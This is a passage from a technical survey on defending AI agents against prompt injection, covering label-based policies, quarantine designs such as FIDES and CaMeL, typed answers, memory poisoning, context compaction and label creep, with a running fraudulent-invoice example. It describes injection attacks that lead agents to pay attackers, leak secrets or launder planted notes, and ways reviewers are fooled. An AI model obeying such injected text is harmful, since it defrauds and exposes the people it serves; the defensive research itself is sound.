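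Labelling each item is the preferred approach in the Agent Framework, because the framework can then hide untrusted items from the main model and show it the rest. Finer labels are useful only if the system keeps the differently labelled parts separate. In the invoice example, a trusted label on the email's arrival date does not help if the model reads the date and the body together. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests a third approach, in which each output carries an estimate of how much information it contains from each source. That would be more precise, but a policy would then have to specify how much influence from a fraudster is acceptable.

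### Who writes the policy

Servers could supply the policies for their own tools, since a tool's author knows best what it does. But a dishonest server could supply a policy that allows everything, and even an honest server run by a bank has no record of which suppliers a company has approved. Copilot CLI has built-in policies for GitHub's tools, while the Agent Framework leaves policies to the agent's developer. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the developer and the user write the policy together. For payments, the company probably has to write at least the final rule itself.

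### Blocking or asking

When a call fails the check, blocking it is safer and asking is more useful. Kim and colleagues measured the difference on 17 office tasks with the model GPT-6.2 Sol. They compared an agent without restrictions to one with a plain context label, which treated everything from files and commands as untrusted and secret:

| | No restrictions | Context label |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, nobody to ask | 94.1% | 35.3% |
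| Attacks that succeeded, nobody to ask | 100% | 0% |
| Tasks completed, with a perfect approver | 96.1% | 60.8% |
| Approvals per completed task | 6.7 | 1.8 |

The attacks were deliberately worst-case: the attacker took full control of the model's output as soon as the planted text reached the model. The approval figures include one request for every call that the defence couldn't guarantee was safe. The context label stopped every attack, but without a person to approve calls, the agent finished little more than a third of its work.

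Kolluri and colleagues found a much smaller downside when they used well-labelled tools on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. An agent that asked before every consequential call needed an average of 48.2 approvals for the tasks it completed. With a context label, it needed 32.4 and had the same completion rate. The share of tasks it completed without any approval rose from 24.3% to 35.5%.

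Reducing the number of permission requests matters because people stop reading them when there are too many. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users approve about 93% of permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. With labels, a request can also show where the data came from and who would gain access to it, but it is unknown whether this leads to better decisions.

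The system can also ask the user to endorse the data instead of approving each call. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, an email contains a to-do list of ten items, each of which needs a consequential call. The user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls, but this risks endorsing text that they overlooked. For a payment, the system should ask the bookkeeper about the account number alone, since that is what a phone call to the supplier can confirm.

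### Asking only when the data matters

Much of what an agent does after reading an email has nothing to do with the email. RTBAS, a system that Zhong and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon University, tries to take advantage of this. Before each step it does the following:

1. A screener picks out the parts of the history that are relevant to the next step.
2. The system joins the labels of those parts only.
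3. It masks every part of the history with a more restrictive label than that join.
4. The model produces its tool call from what is left.
5. If the join breaks the tool's policy, the system asks the user before running the call.

The masking in step 3 makes the shortcut reasonably safe. If the screener wrongly treats a fraudster's email as irrelevant, the model doesn't see the email and can't follow it. If the screener treats the email as relevant, the context becomes untrusted and the user gets a question. Most of the screener's mistakes therefore cause needless questions or leave the model without information it needed. A narrower attack is still possible, because the screener has to read the fraudster's text to judge it, and the text could influence what gets masked.

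Zhong and colleagues tried two screeners. One is a second language model that identifies the relevant parts of the input. The other is a small neural network that uses attention scores, which estimate how strongly each part of the input affected the output. The neural network was right 81% of the time on test data.

Zhong and colleagues tested both screeners on AgentDojo with the older model GPT-4o, in 629 combinations of a task and an attack. In this test they skipped every call that failed the check instead of asking a person to confirm it. No attack that violated the policy succeeded. Compared with an undefended agent under the same attacks, task completion fell by less than 1% with the language-model screener and by 3% with the attention screener. Without attacks it fell by more, 10% and 7.4% respectively. Most of this loss came from the messaging tasks, where completion dropped to 22%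 and 33%. Those tasks often tell the agent to read a web page and act on it, and Zhong and colleagues argue that a person should confirm such actions anyway.

A second test examined the system's questions on 37 handmade tasks in payments, flight booking and shopping. Some tasks required the agent to release private data, for example by giving an airline a card number, and the system was supposed to ask first.

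| | Asked needlessly | Failed to ask when it should have |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every call | 30% | 0% |
| Never ask, mask all private data | 0% | 51% |
| RTBAS, language-model screener | 8% | 11% |
| RTBAS, attention screener | 16% | 11% |

Even if the user refused every request, the agent completed 40% of the tasks with the first screener and 43% with the second. If the user approved every request, it completed 83% and 75%. These results are good, but the test was small and the designers wrote it themselves. Screening roughly doubled the running cost and time. An average banking task took 9.7 seconds with the language-model screener and 4.4 seconds without it.

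### The first label

A policy engine only compares labels, so its guarantee is no better than the judgement of whoever assigned them. RTBAS describes one AgentDojo case in which the planted instructions were in text the user had written. Zhong and colleagues had labelled the user's text as trusted, so the system didn't track the instructions.

On GitHub's server, the authors of the labelling code make these judgements in advance, mostly by considering who is able to write or read each kind of data. pkg.go.dev lists their decisions, including these:

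| Data | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Issues | Untrusted, since outsiders may control the text | Same as the repository |
| Files in a public repository | Untrusted, since anyone can propose a change | Public |
| Files in a private repository | Trusted, since only collaborators can add them | Private |
| Releases | Trusted, since only collaborators publish them | Private if the repository is private or any release is a draft |
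| List of collaborators | Trusted, since GitHub maintains it | Always private |

People can reasonably disagree about which data to trust. Microsoft's account of the same server treats issues in private repositories as trusted, while the code labels all issues untrusted. If a company's support software copied customers' complaints into a private repository as issues, the first rule would treat those complaints as trusted, and a customer could steer the agent by writing one.

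Users soon notice when a label is too strict, because the agent keeps asking about harmless calls, but they get no sign when a label is too lenient. If a clerk has pasted the fraudster's account number into the supplier register, the system now trusts the number and allows a payment that depends only on the register without asking anyone. The Agent Framework's audit log may not help afterwards, since Microsoft describes it as a record of calls that the system blocked or sent for approval. Teams that correct labels only when someone complains will therefore tend to loosen them.

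Unlabelled data needs a default label, and a poor default can undo the protection. In May 2026, the Agent Framework treated data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, as Microsoft acknowledged when it asked users whether the default should be stricter. Microsoft's documentation instead gives the default as untrusted and public, and describes this as failing closed. That default fails closed for integrity but not for confidentiality. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads salaries, the salaries count as public, and the agent may post them. Kim and colleagues show a default that covers both, in which an unlabelled file is untrusted and only the user may read it, but this leads to more questions about harmless files.

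When data has no label, the system built by Kravchenko and colleagues marks it as "unknown" instead of guessing, and lets the agent continue until a check depends on the missing label. An approved procedure then has to assign one, within a limit that the company set beforehand. If no procedure applies, the check fails, so a forgotten label leads to a blocked call that someone can trace to the tool that caused it.

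Somebody still has to vouch for the labels on tools from outside the company. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that MCP should require servers to supply labels, and that companies should use only trusted vendors or have the labels certified before connecting a tool.

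## Quarantining untrusted content and what is derived from it

Once the supplier's email is in the model's context, label checks block every payment that needs a trusted context. Quarantine avoids this by keeping the email out of that context. The model that chooses the tool calls receives only a placeholder name for the email, and a separate model without tools processes the text.

### Two models and a controller

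The software developer Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, divided an assistant into three parts. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller is ordinary software that stores the text, runs the tools and passes material between the two models. Summarising an email works like this:

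1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the latest email and store it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
3. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
4. The privileged model writes a reply containing the name `$VAR2`, and the controller fills in the summary when it displays the reply.

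If the email contains an order to delete the inbox, the quarantined model may obey it, but it can only write text into `$VAR2`. The privileged model must not read the summary either, because an injected instruction could survive in it. Willison allowed one exception, for when the quarantined model only picks from a fixed list of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is on the list before passing it on.

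Quarantine protects by separating untrusted text, and merely marking the text as untrusted does not provide that protection. In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, Gros and Gleave (2026) wrapped untrusted text in a fake tool result, since developers tell models to trust tool results least. They tested seven models on three grading tasks. The wrapping did not broadly help, and it usually made attacks more successful when the models graded maths answers.

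Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one bug that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model removes its protection. The summary can also trick the user, for example into pasting private data into a website. The controller also has to restrict links and images, because just displaying an image can send private data to an attacker's server in the image's address.

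### Variables in FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, combines Willison's pattern with labels. It hides a piece of data only if reading it would make the context label more restrictive. It can do this field by field, so the planning model may see an email's trusted date next to a variable name that stands for the body. The steps are:

1. A tool returns a result, and FIDES compares the label of each field with the context label.
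2. FIDES stores any field with a more restrictive label under a new name, such as `#read_emails_0.body`, and puts only the name in the conversation. The context label stays as it was.
3. The planning model can use the name as an argument in a later call. FIDES fills in the value, which keeps its own label, and then checks the call against the policy.
4. If something has to process the text, the planning model sends a question and the variable's name to a quarantined model. FIDES stores the answer in another variable, which inherits the restrictions on the text.
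5. If the planning model has to see a value itself, it can open the variable. The value's label then joins the context label, and later calls may fail their checks.

Passing data by name lets a system track what influenced the decision to make a call separately from where the call's arguments came from, whereas a single context label merges the two. A policy for a messaging tool can therefore require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted message body.

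The Microsoft Agent Framework hides untrusted results in variables by default. Its quarantined model handles each question separately, with no ongoing conversation. Microsoft notes that this approach saves the main model from reading long untrusted texts, but it adds a second model call and the agent has to work from summaries. Developers can turn off hiding to make an agent easier to debug, and the label checks still apply.

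### How much an answer can carry

The planning model sometimes needs to know something about the hidden text before it can choose the next step. FIDES lets it specify a type for the quarantined model's answer, such as yes or no. Constrained decoding, which prevents a model from generating anything outside a given format, enforces the type. An answer with *n* possible values carries at most log₂ *n* bits:

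| Answer | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of eight categories | 8 | 3 bits |
| A ten-digit account number | 10 billion | about 33 bits |
| Free text | no fixed number | no small bound |

FIDES adds a value's type to its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse untrusted text. If the question is whether an email contains an invoice, a fraudster can force a "yes" but can't use it to tell the planning model what to do next.

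The limit applies to each answer, so the answers to ten yes-or-no questions about the same email can together carry ten bits, enough to select one of 1,024 options. The number of bits is also a poor guide to the possible damage. If the question is "Should the company pay this?", one bit decides whether it pays. Thirty-four bits can specify a fraudster's ten-digit account number, though they are too few to spell out an instruction of any substantial length.

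### Tasks that can be planned without looking

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls and one final reply would complete it whatever the data turned out to be. Write solutions(*d*) for the set of action sequences that complete the task when the data is *d*. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence belongs to solutions(*d*) for every possible *d*:

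⋂ solutions(*d*) ≠ ∅

Otherwise it is data-dependent. Questions to a model do not count as actions here, and a call that passes a variable by name counts as the same call whatever the variable contains.

| Task | Kind | How FIDES can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Send a colleague my three latest emails | Data-independent | Pass the emails by name |
| Send a colleague a summary of them | Data-independent | Have the quarantined model write the summary, then pass it by name |
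| If one of them asks for a meeting, add it to my calendar | Data-dependent | Get a yes or no, open it, then pass the meeting details by name |

So the planning model can handle the first two tasks without opening any variable, but it needs one bit for the third. Costa and colleagues count 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks as data-dependent, compared with 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the messaging tasks.

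Tasks whose steps depend on the data are much harder for designs that settle the whole plan in advance. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, turns the user's request into a program in a Python-like language and checks the data entering and leaving each step. Willison welcomed it as a fix for a flaw in the Dual LLM pattern. *Trident* (2026) tested CaMeL with GPT-4.1 on such tasks. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, it refused a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed.

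*Trident* also presents its own system, with three models. On one measure, attacks against it succeeded 13.9% to 27.8% of the time when the content completely decided the plan. In those tasks, the user has asked the agent to follow instructions in the content, and quarantine can't separate the attacker's instruction from the others because it looks like one of them.

### What FIDES guarantees

Costa and colleagues show that their label checks can enforce two kinds of property. The first is safety, which covers rules that software can check against the record of a run so far, such as a limit on the number of transfers. The second is explicit secrecy, which means that the agent's steps copy no secret to a place an outsider can see. More precisely, if the same steps are applied to two versions of the stored data that differ only in their secrets, the results must look the same to the outsider.

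Noninterference is stronger than explicit secrecy because it also rules out implicit flows. Suppose an agent reads private notes on which suppliers the company will drop, and sends a standard public letter only to those it is keeping. The letter contains no secret, so explicit secrecy holds, but a supplier who knows the routine and receives no letter can infer that it will be dropped. Costa and colleagues accepted this gap because enforcing noninterference would essentially prevent an agent from doing anything publicly visible after reading a secret. Their model also leaves out timing and the size of network messages.

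Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, argues that noninterference is the wrong standard for useful agents. It would reject a calendar assistant whose user has told it to send their availability to anyone who requests a meeting. Dongol compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and checks but a model that never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that the reference agent would not also reveal. An injection that obtains a password reset code therefore counts as a leak, but one that obtains the user's availability does not, because a genuine meeting request would have obtained it too.

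In Dongol's analysis of the Dual LLM pattern, an injection can only corrupt an answer, but the corrupted answer may depend on everything the quarantined model received with the question. So a question about a supplier's email should not include the supplier register as background, because an injected instruction could put private entries from the register into an answer that the agent then sends out.

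### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals, pairing each task with every attack goal in its environment. The planted text named the tools available to the agent. They ran everything five times with GPT-4o and, for task completion, also with o1, an early reasoning model. Both models are now old.

Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o, and 21 succeeded against FIDES. Those 21 succeeded because the planning model could still open a variable and follow the text inside. With label checks, no attacks succeeded against either agent.

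These counts leave out cases that Costa and colleagues reviewed by hand and dismissed. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with checks. Some of the dismissed cases were scoring errors, such as counting a tool call that the policy had blocked. Others were attacks that only changed the text of an answer, for example by making the agent recommend a particular destination. Costa and colleagues do not claim to stop these attacks.

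The checks had a considerable effect on how many tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking them:

| Tasks completed | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o, ordinary agent, checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o, FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4o, FIDES, checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
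| o1, ordinary agent, no checks | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| o1, ordinary agent, checks | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| o1, FIDES, no checks | 77.5% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 79.0% |
| o1, FIDES, checks | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

With checks on, FIDES beat the ordinary agent by an average of 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1. It did worse in the travel tasks, where hiding data helped little because the policy lets many tools run in an untrusted context. GPT-4o also often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls, and o1 handled variables better.

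Some of the failures were intended, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy is meant to prevent. Other tasks succeeded only by luck. In one, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o judged the transaction by its amount and never opened the description, so the context stayed trusted and the policy allowed the change.

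The way Costa and colleagues labelled the data also favoured FIDES. They labelled a field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so no attack could arrive through a field wrongly labelled as trusted. The zero is good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but it doesn't show how often they will be right.

Using o3-mini, Kolluri and colleagues later measured how much human approval FIDES saves. FIDES completed 50.1% of the tasks without approval, against 35.5% for the plain context label, and needed 18.8 approvals instead of 32.4. Their own agent, Prudentia, completed 59.1% without approval by telling the planning model about the labels and policies and making it justify opening a variable. So FIDES failed to complete some tasks without approval because the planning model opened variables needlessly, and better planning can recover those tasks without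 weakening the checks.

### Typed answers in practice

The AgentDojo tests of FIDES left out typed answers, which Costa and colleagues thought unnecessary for most of the tasks. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) tested typed answers in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, using three agents that cannot work without information from untrusted text. The quarantined model could return only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list.

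| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, typed answers | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, typed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The quarantined model gives each product review a score from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supports the product and another for its relevance. The shopping agent sees the median of each score but never the reviews themselves. The scheduling agent gets a list of time slots. These formats preserve nearly everything the agents need.

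Bug reports are harder to compress. The defended agent gets a bug category, file numbers and line numbers, but not the user's explanation of what went wrong. Jacob and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to this loss. They also needed considerable trial and error to find a workable format, and a company would have to repeat this design work for each kind of task.

Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that typed answers can still carry false information, even though they block instructions. A dishonest review can still result in a score of 10, and a misleading bug report can send the agent to the wrong file. Taking the median score limits the effect of one bad review, but this approach rarely works for invoices because there is usually only one.

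### A sound plan with the wrong account number

With FIDES, the office agent could handle the fraudster's invoice as follows:

1. The bookkeeper asks the agent to pay the invoice in the supplier's latest email.
2. FIDES stores the email in a variable.
3. The quarantined model answers "yes" when the planning model asks whether the email contains an invoice.
4. The quarantined model extracts the amount and the account number into two more variables.
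5. The planning model requests a transfer and passes both by name.

The email could not have made the planning model request a second transfer or send the supplier register to an outsider. But the account number belongs to the fraudster, even though every component worked correctly. The email need not contain an injected instruction, since a false statement about the bank details is enough.

In the AgentDojo tests, the policy for sending money checked only whether the decision to call the tool was trusted, and ignored the labels of the arguments, so it would allow this transfer. A stricter policy that requires a trusted account number would block it, but would also block payments for genuine invoices received by email.

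A lookup in the supplier register avoids this. Because ordinary software compares the numbers, the fraudster can't force a "yes" the way they could with the quarantined model. A new or changed number still needs the bookkeeper's phone call, and neither the lookup nor quarantine helps if the register holds the wrong number.

### Stored notes and generated files

Quarantine has to outlast the session if the agent writes notes or files. When a later session loads the office agent's summary of the fraudster's email, the summary looks like one of the agent's own notes. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes this as laundering, because the summary hides the email's untrusted origin. It proposes that a note inherit the untrusted status of its source, even if the agent has reworded the content. The paper also warns that an attacker can plant several notes that agree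 with one another, so agreement between untrusted notes is a poor reason to trust them.

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, describe how a planted note does harm as a sequence:

untrusted write → read into a model's context → high-risk action

A study of three open-source agent frameworks found 31 kinds of stored content that could carry an attacker's text back into a model's context. Its defence interrupts this path at several points and reportedly blocked every attack chain demonstrated in the study. Together with other work on memory, the study suggests a procedure for holding, inspecting and releasing what an agent stores.

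The harness stores notes derived from untrusted content, along with their labels, separately from the files it loads at the start of each session. Zha and Wang also seal the configuration files that the harness loads automatically, so the agent cannot rewrite its own standing instructions.

A pipeline can inspect a note when the agent stores it, when the agent retrieves it, or both. Retrieval needs its own check because, as *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out, memory systems rank notes by how similar they are to the current query and never by trust. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) has a second model review each retrieved note, along with labels for its source, risk and type. This model removes instructions and unverifiable claims that come from untrusted sources. That would catch the note about the fraudster's account, but it would probably also remove an honest supplier's new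 details. An attacker can also try to influence the reviewing model's judgement.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) gives each note a trust score between 0 and 1 that falls as the note ages. Notes below a threshold drop out of use. This suits information that goes stale, but not bank details. An account number that a supplier has used for ten years is more reliable than one that arrived last week, which needs checking.

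Zha and Wang release content from quarantine into trusted memory only as typed records, not as free-form summaries. For a supplier, such a record might contain an identifier, an account number, a date and the name of the person who confirmed the details. The format keeps instructions out, and the confirmation justifies trusting the account number. Until someone confirms the details, the agent can still use the unconfirmed note by asking a quarantined model questions about it. If the agent has to read untrusted material directly, Zha and Wang's system restricts the agent's high-risk tools afterwards.

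The same procedure works for files that the agent generates, such as the table of open invoices. Zha and Wang note that a file has far less influence when only a local checking program reads it than when it goes into a model's context. A simple program can therefore confirm that the table has the expected columns and that its account numbers match the register, then release the columns it has checked to the planning model. A column of suppliers' comments should stay in quarantine, because it is still free text from outsiders.

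Each released record should keep a reference to the email it came from. If the bookkeeper later discovers that the confirming phone call went to the fraudster, the company can find the notes and table rows that depend on that email and quarantine them again.

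## Where label tracking fails

The defences so far work only if everything derived from labelled data keeps its labels. In an ordinary program, each instruction names its inputs, so a tracker can look up their labels and combine them. In a language model, any input token (a word or part of a word) may influence any output token, as Štorek, Holzer and colleagues explain in *GIF* (2026). Nothing in the computation records which input tokens did.

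A harness can therefore pass on too few labels or too many. If it passes on a label only where it sees copied text, it misses influence that leaves no copy. If it passes every label to every output, it misses no influence, but soon everything is labelled untrusted or secret and useful work stops. As with wrongly assigned labels, people notice over-labelling because it causes needless refusals and approval requests, but nothing alerts them to a lost label.

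### Influence that leaves no copy

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of how tracking can miss a source's influence on an output. In one, a research agent reads a web page containing a confidential patient note and a hidden instruction to reword the note in polished language and include it in its memo. The memo describes the patient's lung cancer and treatment, but a search for copied text finds nothing.

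Untrusted text can also decide which tool the agent calls. Suppose a search result contains a claim that the agent must upload its findings to an outside address before running any code, and the agent does so. A tracker could still match the attacker's address, because it appears in the call. But if a supplier's "final notice" email makes the office agent pay that supplier before the others, the call may contain nothing from the email to match, since the amount and account number may both come from the company's own records.

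Stored information can also influence later sessions. For example, an agent might save a confidential revenue forecast in a note and use it in a report three days later. If the harness keeps labels only while a session runs, the note will be unlabelled when the later session starts.

*SPA* (2026) addresses this by storing a label with each saved item and joining it back in when a later query retrieves the item. It also tracks some influence on tool choice, because a verifier checks the agent's plan as a program. If the plan contains an "if", the verifier adds the condition's label to every step inside it, much as Fenton's machine did for implicit flows. This works because the plan spells out the condition. When a model reads an email and decides what to do, the verifier has no written condition to label.

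### Reconstructing the path afterwards

Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint to find lost influence in the log of a finished run. It works like this:

1. It builds a provenance graph, which records where data came from and which tool calls and stored notes it passed through. It saves the graph between sessions, so a note retrieved days later is still linked to its source.
2. For each sensitive call, it looks for traces of untrusted sources in the arguments. It checks for a unique code that it planted in the source, then for shared text, and then for similar meaning, including in individual passages of a long page.
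3. If it finds no trace, it replaces one source with a neutral placeholder such as "No relevant information found" and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the call.

Step 3 can detect influence on tool choice, but the judging model only predicts what the agent would do, without running it again. The step also removes only one source at a time. If two planted notes both give the fraudster's account number, removing either one may change nothing, and the test could clear both.

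Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own benchmark of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Half the scenarios are designed so that untrusted content reaches or influences a sensitive call. They compared NeuroTaint with FIDES, the label-based planner that hides untrusted data in variables. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real flows found.

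| | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.928 | 0.522 |
| Flows found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Found when the evidence was mainly similar meaning (85 cases) | 88.2% | 47.1% |
| Found when only the removal test could help (40 cases) | 92.5% | 42.5% |

This comparison probably overstates NeuroTaint's advantage. Its designers built the benchmark around the kinds of flow it is designed to detect, although they fixed the scenarios and correct answers before comparing the systems. FIDES also raised no alarms in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. That looks more like a problem with the test setup than a limit of labels. Without those four frameworks, FIDES's F1 would be about 0.58.

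FIDES's false alarms are also partly due to its purpose. It cannot rule out influence, so it treats a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive call as evidence of a flow. This rule is sensible for preventing harm but poor for explaining what happened. The two systems performed almost identically on two older benchmarks that score whether an agent behaved unsafely.

NeuroTaint's main limitation is that its audit happens after the payment has gone out, even though it adds only about a quarter of a second per run. The audit could still help the company find the notes and later payments that a fraudster's email influenced.

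### Labels lost in a summary

Label tracking can also fail in long sessions. When a conversation approaches the model's context limit, the harness has a model summarise the earlier turns and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. The summary mixes the user's words with text from documents and possibly from attackers, and it may not record who wrote what.

*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Every time, the harness inserted the summary as a user message. This matters for defences such as Progent, which derives a list of permitted tool calls from the user's latest message, because after compaction that message is the summary.

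In one test, the user gave the agent a landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice came from an attacker and contained a different account number, but no instructions. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. When Progent worked from the summary, its policy allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%) with one policy-writing model and in 59% with a stronger one. The policy never allowed that payment when Progent worked from the user's words. In a follow-up test, an agent with the summary-based policy sent the money to the attacker's account in 33 of 80 runs.

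Fei and colleagues changed Progent to write a new policy for each request. Its usual integration writes one policy per session, which a later summary can't alter. But in their tests without attacks, the agent finished only 7 of 60 second tasks under the fixed policy, compared with 41 of 60 when Progent wrote a new policy for each request.

Better summaries would solve only part of the problem. Recent models flagged injected *instructions* in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they rarely flagged an account number presented as ordinary data. Fei and colleagues prove that this difficulty is general. Let *p*(genuine) be the probability that a system allows a payment to the account in a genuine record, and *p*(forged) the same for a forged one. For any system that sees only text and not who wrote it:

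*p*(genuine) − *p*(forged) ≤ TV

The total variation distance (TV) measures how different genuine and forged inputs are, from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (always distinguishable). If a fraudster imitates a supplier's notices perfectly, TV is 0, and the system will accept the forgeries as often as the real notices.

One solution is to give the agent and the policy writer different inputs. The harness attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message on arrival and keeps the messages unchanged through compaction. The agent reads the summary that compaction produces, while the policy writer receives only the tagged messages. If a tagged message is missing, altered or out of order, the agent gets no permissions. In 40 attacked runs with this gate, the agent worked from the summary and no attacker action succeeded.

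The gate protects an account number that the user has stated. If the bookkeeper writes "pay the invoice" and the number comes only from the supplier's email, the policy writer still has to rely on that email. The company then needs to verify the email's source or check the number against the supplier register.

OpenAI has fixed part of the problem in Codex. Since October 2026, the component that reviews Codex's actions has attributed summaries to the assistant instead of the user. Fei and colleagues edited saved summaries to say, falsely, that the user had requested a payment. The earlier version of the reviewer approved the payment in 5 of 33 cases, and the new version approved it in none.

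### What a refusal reveals

Even a successful block can leak information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an example in which an injected instruction tells an agent to read `/etc/shadow`, which holds password data on Linux. The policy engine blocks the read, but if the error is "permission denied" instead of "file not found", the agent learns that the file exists and can email this fact to the attacker. The email contains nothing from the file, so ordinary taint tracking has no label to attach to it. An attacker could also try many file names and use the refusals to work out which files the company protects.

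Denning warned of a similar leak in ordinary programs through deliberately caused refusals. Chinaei's system, ARM, adds each refusal to a provenance graph and links it to the next tool call. ARM blocks that call too if the refusal might have influenced it. Because ARM has no access to the model's reasoning, it assumes such influence whenever a call follows a refusal.

This will block some harmless calls. If ARM refuses the office agent a payment, for example, it may also stop the agent from emailing the bookkeeper about the problem. The published procedure would then link that second refusal to the next call, so one refusal could lead to a series of blocks. ARM stopped all three attacks in Chinaei's evaluation, but each attack was designed to show one of ARM's features. The evaluation did not measure how often ARM would interrupt normal work.

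### When everything becomes secret

ARM's caution is one example of over-labelling. Over-labelling can also happen gradually, as labels accumulate while an agent works and nothing removes them. Researchers call this label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates how label creep depends on the way a company arranges its agents. The simulation used thousands of artificial tasks, each a set of tool calls in which some calls need the results of others. Certain calls introduced a "secret" label, and every agent that received labelled data kept the label from then on. The researchers measured the share of tool calls that introduced the secret label or ran under it.

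Several design choices made a difference:

- **Direct connections reduced label creep.** If agents communicate through a central coordinator, it collects every label and passes them on. In one setting with five working agents, this added about 5 percentage points to the share of secret calls, compared with an ideal layout for each task.
- **Using more agents also helped**, because each had its own context. But the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents.
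- **Giving the secret-producing tools to a few dedicated agents** lowered the share in every layout. A company could, for example, let only one agent read salaries.

No arrangement solved the problem, because a step that needs the result of a secret step must carry its label even in the ideal layout. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need declassification. Their simulation involved no language models or real tasks, so it is stronger evidence about which designs are better than about how much work a company would lose.

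### Keeping only the labels that mattered

One way to slow label creep is to pass on only the labels of inputs that influenced the output. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*. Costa and colleagues describe the procedure as finding the messages that influenced a response, then generating the response again from those messages alone. The new response should be about as useful as the original, and it needs only the labels of those messages.

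Suppose an agent has read the supplier register and ten emails, and the bookkeeper asks for a supplier's registered address. If a second response generated from the register alone is equally good, it doesn't need the emails' labels, because the emails were not in its context and it cannot copy anything from them.

Permissive propagation can still miss influence from the selection step. The system looked at all the messages to decide which ones to keep, so a discarded email could have influenced that decision. The label is therefore no longer guaranteed to include *every* source of influence. Siddiqui and colleagues tested two ways of selecting inputs and compared them with asking the model to predict the right label itself. Their method gave a more permissive label in over 85% of cases. More permissive labels make the system more useful, but they are an improvement only if they are also correct.

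Geometric information flow (GIF) measures how much each passage of the input influences the output, instead of choosing which inputs to keep. A model represents each token internally as a list of numbers. A passage has more influence if slightly changing its numbers would cause a larger change in the probabilities of the next output token.

Štorek and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens job applications. The company requires five years of experience, but an applicant with two years hides an instruction in their CV for the agent to recommend hiring them at $200,000, and the agent complies. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence to the injected instruction, 27 to the company's criteria and 16 to the rest of the text. A single label on the whole context would show only that it contained something untrusted.

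The measure comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let *U* be a small random change to the passage and *Y* the next token. Their mutual information, *I*(*U*; *Y*), is how much the token reveals about the change. Štorek and colleagues prove, in a form that a computer has checked, that:

*I*(*U*; *Y*) ≤ ½ Σ log(1 + *τλᵢ*) + *o*(*τ*)

Here *τ* sets the size of the change, and each *λᵢ* describes how strongly the output responds to a change in one direction. The last term is an error that becomes negligible compared with *τ* as the change gets smaller.

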